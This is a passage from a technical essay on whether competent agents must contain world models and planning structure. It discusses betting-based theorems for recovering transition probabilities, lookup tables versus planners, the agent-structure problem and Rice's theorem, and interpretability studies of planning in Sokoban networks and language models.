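For a transition probability of 0.5, this gives:

| Maximum depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
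| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |

The first bound is uninformative, because a guess of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5. In the others, depth matters more than reliability. Even if a system's success rate may fall to half the best possible, its behaviour reveals its environment almost as precisely as a perfect system's would.

### Choices as bets

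The proof works by offering the system bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often "right" leads from cell 2 to cell 3. She puts the system in cell 1 and gives it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can start with "left" and then get from cell 2 to cell 3 at most k times in ten attempts, or it can start with "stay" and then do so more than k times. Neither opening move has any effect in cell 1. For each attempt, the system has to return to cell 2 and go right, and it can't influence whether it slips. Its only meaningful choice is therefore the opening move, which amounts to a bet on the number of successes.

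The observer repeats this for different values of k:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Opening move if δ = 0 | Opening move if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | stay | stay |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | stay | either |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left | either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left | left |

A perfect system switches from "stay" to "left" when k reaches 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10, which happens to be right. A system with δ = 0.5 may take the worse bet if its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8. Ten attempts require a goal of depth 21, because each attempt takes two subgoals and the opening move takes one more.

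For a perfect system, the general bound is looser than necessary. The switch comes within about one attempt of the average number of successes, so at depth 51, which allows 25 attempts, the error is at most about 0.04, rather than the 0.10 given by the general bound. On the original line without the slippery floor, one attempt per transition is enough, because one side of each bet is certain to win and the other is certain to lose. Any system with δ below 1 therefore has to pick the winning side.

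Rare events are much harder to recover. If p = 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability, so a competent system might treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents that are imperfect or have short horizons need to learn only the more common transitions.

### Immediate goals

The second theorem concerns systems that accept only goals they must reach at the next step. Even a policy that is optimal for every such goal cannot be used to bound any individual transition probability.

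The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal for immediate goals. In such an environment, the chance of getting from cell 2 to cell 3 is the same for every action, but it could be any number from 0 to 1. An observer can't rule out any of these values by watching what the system chooses.

This differs from the first theorem because an immediate goal makes the system compare actions, while a bet makes it compare one outcome of an action with the opposite outcome of the same action. If the goal is cell 3 and the system goes right from cell 2, the observer learns that "right" is at least as likely to work as "left" or "stay". The chances could be 0.9 for "right" and 0.1 for each of the others, or 0.02 and 0.01. She learns a ranking, which excludes some environments, but not how likely any action is to work.

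In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure how much an observer can learn about an environment from competence at a single longer-term goal. They assume that each state has a fixed reward, at least two rewards differ, and the policy collects as much reward over time as possible. The observer knows the rewards and initially considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. Each of the 243 deterministic policies on the line of five cells is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to 1/243 of the original set, which gives the observer log₂ 243 ≈ 7.9 bits of information.

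This is some information, but no finite number of bits can specify even one transition probability exactly. The result is also the same for every policy, including "go right in every cell". If an observer knows that a machine that always goes right is optimal, she learns as much about its surroundings as she would from an elaborate policy. Most of that information comes from knowing that the policy is optimal.

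### Which goals to remove

The first theorem assumes competence at every goal up to a certain depth, but its proof needs only the bets. The line has 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 combinations of a cell, an action and a next cell. With ten bets for each, 750 goals are enough to recover every transition probability to within 0.16 if the system is perfect. Which inputs we remove matters more than how many, because a policy restricted to the immediate goals determines no transition probability, even though there are 32,767 of them (one for each non-empty set of the 15 combinations of a cell and an action).

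Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, extend this by treating each transition separately. If a system does well on the goals that depend on one transition, its choices reveal the probability of that transition, however badly it does on other goals. Their error bound, for failure rates below one half, is also tighter. In their example with a horizon of 100, it limits the error to about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 5.3 under the earlier bound.

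A system's behaviour on goals at which it is not competent is a poor guide to its environment. Lu and colleagues prove that if a system does badly on some set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be good. An observer who assumed the system was competent might then infer the false model.

The experimenters tested how much this matters in a maze with 625 states. The agent planned its route using what it had learned from limited experience of the maze. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. However, the test compares the agent's choices with the true transition probabilities, so the experimenter must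 already know these or have good estimates. The test can confirm that an agent's choices fit part of the world, but it can't be used to discover what that part is like.

### Agents that sometimes fail completely

Hardly any real system has the same failure rate for every goal. Lu and colleagues prove that if a deterministic policy is suboptimal and depends only on the current state and the goal, then for any δ below 1, its failure rate exceeds δ on some sufficiently deep goal. The first theorem implies that even a very unreliable agent must encode an extremely accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. This is valid, but their result means few agents will meet the condition.

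Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents that clearly violate their assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five next states. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience. Every agent they tested failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. They then used a simplified version of their betting procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from each agent's choices. The average errors were:

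| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The estimates were fairly good for agents with enough experience, even though the worst-case guarantee had failed. Deeper goals helped less when agents had little experience, probably because their model of the environment was poor and more questioning could not improve it. Richens and colleagues conclude that a low average failure rate on deep goals can be enough to reveal a world model.

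The experiment shows that an observer can recover much of these agents' world models from their choices alone. It doesn't show that agents develop world models without help, because the experimenters built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a theorem for the case the experiment explored. The theorem assumes only good average performance over a range of tasks, and it also turns prediction into a series of two-way bets.

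### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem requires a deterministic policy and a system that can observe the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements but adds some conditions.

If the policy may be random, the failure rate has to be below one half. A system that tossed a coin before each bet would pick the better side half the time. Its overall chance of success would be exactly one half, since one side or the other always wins. That is at least half the best possible chance, so the system would have δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about its environment. For lower failure rates, the error after N attempts is at most

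√( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

With p = 0.5, δ = 0 and 25 attempts, this comes to about 0.18, compared with 0.10 under the original theorem. The error still shrinks towards zero as the number of attempts grows.

The same bound holds if the system can't see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same to it, because the bets require so little skill. A system that moves at random will eventually have gone right from cell 2 ten times, and nothing it could see would improve its chances on those attempts. It only has to choose the right first move, and it may win its bet without being able to tell that it has.

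The result therefore depends on setting goals that concern the true states of the environment and don't penalise taking a long time. If the goals instead concern what the system observes, and all states look alike, then the best policies don't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover the probabilities from them. Cifuentes suggests that a time penalty might also make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

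The goals can also be made smaller. Written out in full, a bet on ten attempts lists all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures, but Cifuentes shows that, for deterministic policies, goals with only two alternatives are enough. Suppose an observer asks the system to choose between three successes in a row and one failure. On the slippery floor these have probabilities 0.7³ = 0.343 and 0.3, so a perfect system chooses the successes. If she asks for four successes in a row instead, their probability drops to 0.240 and the system chooses the failure. These two answers are enough for her to calculate that p lies between about 0.68 and 0.72. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than under the original bound, and the number of goals grows only in proportion to n.

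### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues take their theorem to show that a general agent must learn a world model. They contrast this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit representations of it. The two claims are less opposed than they seem, because the theorem proves only that information about the environment can be recovered from the agent's policy. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent contains or uses a representation of the environment.

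A lookup table shows the difference. An engineer could store the right opening move for each of the 750 bets on the line, along with directions from each cell to every other. The system would win its bets as often as possible, and an observer could infer the slipperiness of cell 2 from its choices. But given one of these goals, the system would only retrieve "left" or "stay". It would not use the number 0.7, although the engineer probably needed something like it to fill in the table. A table that covered every goal up to some depth would be far larger, and the theorem would apply to it in the same way.

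Whether an observer can recover a world model thus depends on the system's behaviour, and any two systems whose behaviour matches completely will give the same estimates. It also depends on the environment. If someone dried the floor of cell 2, the table would make the same choices and the observer would still estimate 0.7. That estimate would now be false, and the table would no longer be competent at all of its bets. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming competence in the actual environment.

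Richens and colleagues also describe a version for agents that are competent only according to their own world model. The same procedure then recovers that model, even if it is wrong. If an observer offered bets about cell 4 to the planner whose model swapped left and right in cells 4 and 5, it would bet that "right" leads to cell 3, and she would discover its mistake. This looks more like finding out what a system believes, but it assumes that the system has a model, and a table that copied the planner's choices would give the same answers.

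A policy can contain a world model that the mechanism behind it doesn't use, so researchers have to examine the mechanism to find out whether it uses one. Some train a second program to read the state of a game board from the activity inside a neural network, then alter that activity as if a piece had moved, and check whether the network's choice of move changes to match. If it does, the information about the board was one of the causes of the choice. As Richens and colleagues note, looking inside can also uncover knowledge that their method would miss. A system might use an accurate world model but plan so badly with it that it fails most of its goals, and an observer then couldn't reliably recover the model from the policy.

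Broad competence can reveal a world model if we also assume that the system's memory holds no more than it needs. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* considers a regulator that receives its information in two stages. Suppose a robot glimpses a ball on a line of cells through fog, writes itself a note about where the ball might be, and only then learns which game it has to play. If the only possible game is to guess which half of the line the ball is in, one word is enough. If the games include bets on every cell at all sorts of odds, the note has to record how likely each cell is, because any two different sets of probabilities call for different play in at least one game. If the note is also as short as possible, it contains nothing else. The robot's memory is then equivalent to a probability for each possible position of the ball, which is a model in a much more demanding sense than Conant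 and Ashby's.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise applies the question to the agent's memory instead of its policy. In the theorems about goal-conditioned policies, the agent receives its task as an input, and the observer finds its world model by varying that input. If the agent's only input is its own history, any information it has about the world and the task has to be in its memory.

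The requirement that the note be as short as possible concerns the mechanism, since two robots could play every game identically while one keeps a short note and the other keeps a complete record of what it saw. The proof doesn't apply to a table with an entry for every history, because such a table distinguishes between glimpses that make no difference to where the ball probably is. Even a robot with the shortest possible note might look up its next move in a smaller table, with one entry for each combination of note and game, so the proof shows what the robot has to remember but not that it plans its moves.

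## When does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

A robot that remembers exactly what it needs might still choose its moves from a lookup table, so proving that competent systems need world models wouldn't show that they plan. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agents, asked a stronger question, whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He meant, roughly, an architecture that has a world model and a goal, and searches over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. *Agent structure problem*, a page by the research group Dovetail, presents a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure.

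"Agent-like behaviour" and "agent-like structure" are both vague terms, as Garrabrant admitted. If we define agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like structure can produce, the implication is true by definition and we learn nothing about any actual system. For a useful answer, we have to describe the behaviour without mentioning structure, then show that this behaviour implies agent-like structure.

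### Where a table comes from

A lookup table with an agent's policy does no searching, but Garrabrant didn't count it as a direct counterexample to the claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. His reason was that perhaps the only way to get such a table is to use an agent to work out the entries. His longer version of the claim allows the agent-like structure to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to our attention.

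The last of these deals with a trick in which a short program prints every possible table of a given size, including one for any policy we like. Neither the program nor the printing involves a planner, but someone still has to find the right table. On the line of five cells, a person could try all 243 tables and keep one that always ends up in cell 3, but that is itself a search, using the real line instead of a model. Finding the right table by luck is practically impossible when the tables are larger. The table for ten steps on the line has over 12 million entries, so the chance that a randomly filled one matches a given policy is about 1 in 10⁵⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

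If Block's table came into existence by cosmic accident, it would still be an exception, so the claim can only be about what is probable. Garrabrant compares it to the idea that correlation does imply causation. If two clocks always agree, something probably connects them, perhaps a radio signal, even if neither drives the other.

A reader of Garrabrant's post raised the case of the digger wasp *Sphex*. In the usual story, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she inspects inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres in the meantime, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects again, and may do so dozens of times. Real wasps vary more than the story suggests. Her routine helps feed her young, but she doesn't seem to be comparing plans. The reader asked Garrabrant whether he would deny that she is an agent or treat her as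 part of a larger one. In the larger agent, evolution did the searching by trying out earlier wasps, and their environments served as its world model.

One response was that this makes the claim too easy. If a world model can be anything that carries information about the environment, and a search can be any process that yields information about outcomes, then the claim is almost guaranteed to be true, because reliably producing a specific outcome takes information about that outcome. But the claim then means little more than that something, somewhere, processed the relevant information, which is as true of a thermostat as of a chess champion. Garrabrant replied that he does want his definition to include evolution. He also suspects that evolution alone can't get much further than the wasp without producing creatures that search for themselves. That suspicion is more interesting, because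 it would put the structure inside the system once the behaviour is rich enough. Ant colonies are some evidence against it, since they cope with many situations although no part of them obviously plans.

If only the engineer who filled in the table's entries did any searching, the table itself doesn't search, so under a structural criterion it is evidence of an agent but isn't one. Garrabrant's wider claim, which includes causal history, could therefore be true even if the answer to the matching question is no. A behaviourist can also accept the wider claim, by calling the table an agent and treating its origin as a separate matter.

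### Rice's theorem

Garrabrant wondered whether any class of architectures could be specified equally well by what the programs do and by how they are written. He noticed that this seems to conflict with the spirit of a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. A property of computable functions is non-trivial if some of them have it and others don't. Rice proved that, for any such property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the function it computes has that property.

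The proof is short. Suppose someone has an agency checker, which reports for any program whether the function it computes is an agent's policy. Pick a program A that passes. Now take any program P and write a new program that first runs P, ignores the result, and then does exactly what A would do. If P eventually stops, the new program computes the same function as A and passes. If P runs forever, the new program never outputs anything and presumably fails. The checker would therefore tell us whether P ever stops. But Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist. (If a program that never outputs anything did count as an agent, the same trick would work with a non-agent in place of A.)

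If agency depends only on the function a program computes, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it is an agent. Agency can still be a real property, just as every program either stops or doesn't, even though no algorithm can always tell which. Many programs are also easy to classify. But agent-like behaviour can't exactly match any structure that an algorithm can always find by inspecting the code, because that algorithm would then detect agency in every program. A one-way claim, that agent-like behaviour implies some structure, could still be true, and so could a claim about most programs.

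The theorem does not rule out checking a program that has a small, finite set of inputs and always answers. If there are five possible inputs, a checker can run the program on all five and compare the results with a list of the 243 possible policies. Both conditions are necessary. If the program might run forever in cell 4, the checker might wait forever. With infinitely many inputs, the checker can fail even on programs that always answer. Suppose a program receives a whole number n, runs P for n steps, and outputs "left" if P has stopped by then and "right" otherwise. Finding out whether it ever gives two different outputs requires knowing whether P ever stops.

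Real machines have limited memory and don't last forever, so strictly speaking the problem doesn't apply to them either. In practice this helps little, because nobody can test a robot on all 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ sequences of pictures it might see in a minute.

### Steering things far away

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) expects people to attack the conjecture with Rice's theorem and says he wouldn't be persuaded, because neither real agents nor real environments are arbitrary programs. A similar argument would "prove" that learning is impossible, since it would take exponentially many examples in an arbitrary world, but the actual world is more orderly. Wentworth considers a proof useful if it works in at least one framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks.

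His premise is that a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. He wants to conclude that the system very probably contains a world model and a search process, and that this probability approaches 1 as the system becomes larger or more powerful. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the post, gives a reason to expect this. To control something distant, a system has to manage the steps in between and offset anything that might interfere, and both seem to require prediction. Ruthenis's example is a thermostat that could keep a room at the right temperature while a hostile civilisation tried to cool it.

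Wentworth uses "search" to mean a part of the system that accepts any of a fairly broad range of goals and returns a plan. It need not try every action in turn. This part has to be a module, meaning that the only information that passes between it and the rest of the system, apart from random noise, is the goal going in and the plan coming out. The world model is another module, which takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. The planner on the line of five cells is a miniature version, although it accepts only five goals. Wentworth gives no credit to theorems that show only that a system behaves *as if* it had these parts, and he counts Conant and Ashby's theorem among them.

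In the comments, Alex Flint suggested some possible counterexamples: a nuclear bomb, which changes everything around it; a virus, which can leave a whole population coughing; and a computer with a program that exploits an unknown software flaw, which can wait a day and then take over machines across the internet. Adam Jermyn replied that their steering isn't robust, because the bomb does the same thing whatever its surroundings, people become immune to the virus, and the exploit works only until someone patches the flaw. Eigil Rischel, like Garrabrant, appealed to history, arguing that hardly any possible state of a computer includes such an exploit, so a programmer must have put it there. Flint answered that hardly any arrangement of atoms is a programmer either, and that a person is far more complicated than an exploit. If we trace the exploit to its author because it is improbable, we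 should also trace the author to evolution, and it isn't clear where to stop and say we have found the agent.

Flint also questioned whether agents need Wentworth's separate modules. One agent might build a world model and then improve a plan in small steps by testing it against the model. Flint describes another that draws several candidate models, scores each by its fit with the evidence, adjusts the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it under each model, with more weight for the better models, and repeats. It should arrive at the same plan in the long run, using more computation, but its memory never contains a single model that represents its overall beliefs. So good planning doesn't strictly require separate modules, though Flint thought it would be very interesting to show that the *most efficient* planners have to keep modelling and planning separate.

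### An attempt at a formula

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which Alex Altair published in 2024 after working with a team of six, sketches what a theorem might look like. Altair calls the things under test policies, but they have insides as well as outputs, so "systems" is clearer here. The sketch has four ingredients:

- a varied class of environments, in each of which every system runs for T steps
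- a measure of performance across all of them, from which we keep the systems that fall short of the ideal by at most ε
- a limit L on the length of a system's description
- a degree of agent structure, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent

The hope is to find a function g such that every system that survives the selection satisfies

degree of structure ≥ g(L, T, ε),

where g gets close to 1 as T grows, ε shrinks and L becomes tight. Someone who knew the size of a trained network, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate the least agent structure it must contain.

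The environments must be varied because a simple trick can do well in a narrow class. In mazes without loops, for example, a system that always follows the left wall will reach the end. The limit L must leave room for at least the description of an ideal agent, or it will exclude capable agents as well.

The formula isn't a theorem, and Altair doesn't even call it a conjecture, because most of its terms are still undefined. For example, nobody has said how to measure a degree of agent structure. Without further requirements, g could also be 0 everywhere, which would make the inequality true but uninformative. Altair would find a disproof as exciting as a proof. According to Dovetail, a disproof would mean that some systems can perform reliably in many environments without having agent-like structure, and that these systems would be less dangerous.

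### Keeping the tables out

Without the limit on length, the hoped-for result would fail, because a lookup table can match any system that does well for a limited time T. The limit helps because the table's length grows exponentially with T, while a program that computes its actions can stay the same length.

Alfred Harwood, in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calculates how short a lookup table can be. The table may use a code to compress its entries, but it has to keep a separate entry for each input and each output. The best code gives shorter codewords to more common entries. An entry that appears a times out of N should have a codeword log₂(N/a) bits long, so when all the entries are different, the table takes at least N log₂ N bits.

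Suppose a box contains a 10,000-bit program and gives the right answers to 502 questions, with no two questions or answers alike. A table of these questions and answers would have 1,004 entries and need at least 10,011 bits, so the box can't be using only a table. We can conclude this without trying every question, but we need to know the program's length, which is a fact about the inside of the box.

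The result does not show what the box does instead. It may compute some other function that happens to agree so far, or it may be a hybrid of calculation and lookup. For example, to square the last digit of a number, a program could calculate the last digit and then look up its square in a ten-row table. Harwood counts this as calculating the function, because the first step captures something about it. One commenter proposed counting distinct outputs instead, which gives a safer estimate of how large the table in such a hybrid must be. Counting outputs would be nearly useless for a system on the line, which has only three possible outputs.

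A limit on length can also favour the table. The policy for the five cells fits into about eight bits, because there are only 243 possible policies. A planner takes far more than that in any ordinary programming language, so a tight limit would exclude the planner and keep the table. Harwood notes that a table may be shorter whenever a function has few inputs and a long program. Removing inputs from an agent's policy therefore weakens the inference from behaviour to structure, even if nothing inside the agent changes.

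A behaviourist could accept Harwood's argument about lookup tables. Harwood agrees that there isn't much interesting difference between two programs that give the same output for every conceivable input. He cares about tables because realistic cases have more possible inputs than a table could hold, so a table and a calculation will eventually give different outputs.

Altair's other way to exclude tables is to require robustness, by widening the class of environments until it includes histories for which the table has no row. Cross proves a small theorem along these lines in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*. The systems are finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. They read their input one symbol at a time, change state with each symbol, and give the action attached to the state they end in. The environment grows without limit, and a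 system is more robust the faster its total number of expected successes grows with it. A table here is a finite list with one default action for everything else. In a large enough environment, almost every task is off the list, so the table's total grows no faster than that of a machine that always gives the default action.

Any system more robust than every such constant machine is therefore not a table. It must take at least two different actions, each on infinitely many inputs. With finitely many states, it can do this only by using loops, either separate ones or a single loop that passes through states with different actions.

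This proves that behaviour implies structure for finite automata, but the structure is very modest. Even a machine that goes left when its input ends in 0 and right when it ends in 1 has it. Cross says it is a long way from what we would need to call a system an agent.

### Assuming simplicity

It seems hard to infer a system's structure from its behaviour without assuming something about its insides. Suppose a sealed box has a red button on top and a wire coming out of the side, and the wire carries a current while someone holds down the button. The button probably closes a switch, but it might instead send a radio signal to a computer, which does some calculations and signals a motor to close the circuit. Unless there is a noticeable delay, pressing the button won't distinguish the two. To conclude that the box contains only a switch, we have to assume that it does its job in roughly the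 simplest way.

Even without this assumption, behaviour implies a little structure. If a system can repeat a number it heard a minute ago, something must have stored the number. Suppose a machine can press two buttons, one that raises a counter and one that lowers it, and the buttons' roles change from one trial to the next. If the machine always brings the counter to 10, it must register which button does what. It could then follow one of two fixed lists of reactions, so its success implies memory but not planning.

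Simplicity doesn't always favour agents either, as the eight-bit table shows. For actual systems, the answer depends on which structures evolution, engineers or training tend to produce, which is partly an empirical question. Nayebi predicts that competent networks of different designs will have similar internal organisation, though different tests of competence select for different structures.

### Inside a Sokoban player

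Researchers can test whether a trained network contains a plan by training a *probe*, a small program that tries to predict future moves from the numbers inside the network. To find out whether the network uses the plan, they have to change those numbers and see whether its behaviour changes to match. They can sometimes also work out how the network computes a plan by reading its weights, the fixed numbers set by training, which tells them how it handles inputs they haven't tried.

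*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses probes and interventions to study a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned from rewards alone, and its designers gave it no explicit world model. Earlier researchers had noticed that it solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move. This suggests planning, though a collection of learned tricks might have the same effect.

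For each square of the grid, a probe took 32 numbers from the network and predicted whether a box would leave that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the player's own path. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they changed when one turned out to be blocked. The predictions also became more accurate when the network had to stand still for five steps.

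To test whether these plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They then changed the network's internal state by adding numbers that, according to the probe, meant "never go here" along the short route and pointed towards the long one. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route, with results for random changes of similar size in brackets.

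| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | Box takes the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

This is good evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it *evaluates* them is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples where the network appears to drop a bad route. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

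*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the weights of another network of the same type. The network's state consists of 96 grids of numbers, 59 of which store planned movements, each for a particular direction or combination of directions. Erasing what these 59 grids carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The weights that connect the grids encode where a push in each direction leads, so they extend a route square by square. Walls produce negative numbers, which travel back along a route and erase it. If two routes remain, the stronger one suppresses the other.

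The researchers used this account to change what the network can do. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. They also found that probes had given some weight to grids that merely correlated with the plan. For the player's own movements, changing the correct grids redirected the network 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the intervention based on the probe.

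Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that pursues a goal by its own internal reasoning. It seems to have all three parts of Garrabrant's structure in some form, but it is much less clear that it has Wentworth's modules. The same weights represent where a push leads and carry out the search, and the network can't be given any goal except getting boxes onto targets, wherever those are. It looks more like Flint's tangled planner than the tidy planner on the line.

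### Language models

Some critics describe large language models as huge lookup tables that return patterns from their training data with some randomness. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that this can't fully explain how the models work, because a pure lookup table has no answer for an input it hasn't stored.

One of Yetman's examples is a network that learned the board game Othello from millions of lists of moves, without any information about the rules or the board. It made legal moves 99.99% of the time. The researchers then retrained it with a quarter of the game's possible continuations missing from the data, and it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games. In the other example, researchers gave a language model sixty pairs of colour codes and names from one part of the spectrum and tested it on colours from another part. The right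 name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The figure was 36% when the researchers rotated all the pairs, so that each code had an unfamiliar name but the relations between colours stayed the same, and 13% when they shuffled the pairs randomly.

A defender of the table view might say that the table is fuzzy, meaning that it groups similar inputs together. A fuzzy translator that stored "kitten" as *chaton* could also translate "kitty", because the two words share several pairs of adjacent letters. Yetman replies that such a system is already using representations, because it compares inputs with stored features. This seems right, but it means that the fuzzy-table view differs little from the view that the system uses representations, and that almost any successful generalisation will count against the table view.

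Yetman doesn't think behaviour alone could ever prove that a system has a particular internal structure. Suppose Maha picks up her children from school by a route she has never driven. She may have a map in her head, but she may instead have tried every street, or just kept turning right. Yetman therefore turns to probes and interventions, but warns that probes can mislead. In one study, probes that used a language model's internal activations to distinguish true statements from false ones did much worse on negated versions of the same statements, and some did worse than chance. They had apparently detected something that merely correlated with truth in the training examples.

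If Yetman is right, language models contain more than lookup tables, but this doesn't make them agents. The Othello network, for example, was trained to make legal moves, and nothing in these results suggests that it was trying to win.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) uses the same comparison to claim that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. For example, a model might do much worse than a person at chess with slightly changed rules. The theory is about performance and doesn't settle the mechanism, since a planner whose world model was accurate only for familiar tasks would fit it as well as a lookup table would.

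The latest argument listed on *Agent-Structure Problem*, a topic page of the forum LessWrong, is from March 2026 and is that language models resemble giant lookup tables of shallow circuits. A circuit is a small piece of computation inside the network. It is shallow because each pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can run in sequence. On this view, the model quickly selects circuits that suit the problem and feeds their results into further circuits. The argument is meant to explain why models became so capable without becoming the relentless optimisers some people had expected. It fits the observation that models often try one strategy after another and make little use of earlier failures.

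Even if this is correct, such a model isn't a table in Harwood's sense, because it looks up ways of calculating, not answers. The argument also assumes that a model, which produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, passes only that token on to the next step. It would then carry forward only about ten bits. Several people replied that the model retains much more, because when it processes a later position in the text, it can also use the internal states it computed at earlier positions. If an early layer computes a decision at one word, later layers can use that decision at every following word, even if it never appears in the text. The number of layers still limits how long such a chain of calculations can be, but a large model has around a hundred layers.

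Experiments on rhyme suggest that models use this memory to plan, although not very far ahead. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it represents a future word and this representation both causes the word to appear and shapes the words before it. For instance, a model that represents "accountant" in advance has to write "an" rather than "a". This ability grew with size in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes could predict the second rhyme particularly well from the end of the first line, and better in larger models. The probe results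 alone show that the information is present, but not that the models use it.

These experiments test for plans that a model never writes down. A model that reasons in writing can list several options, predict what each would lead to and pick one. Each sentence becomes part of the input for the next, so no single pass through the network has to contain the whole search. Whether the system has agent-like structure then depends on where we draw its boundary, since the search may be in the network and its written reasoning together even if it isn't in the network alone.
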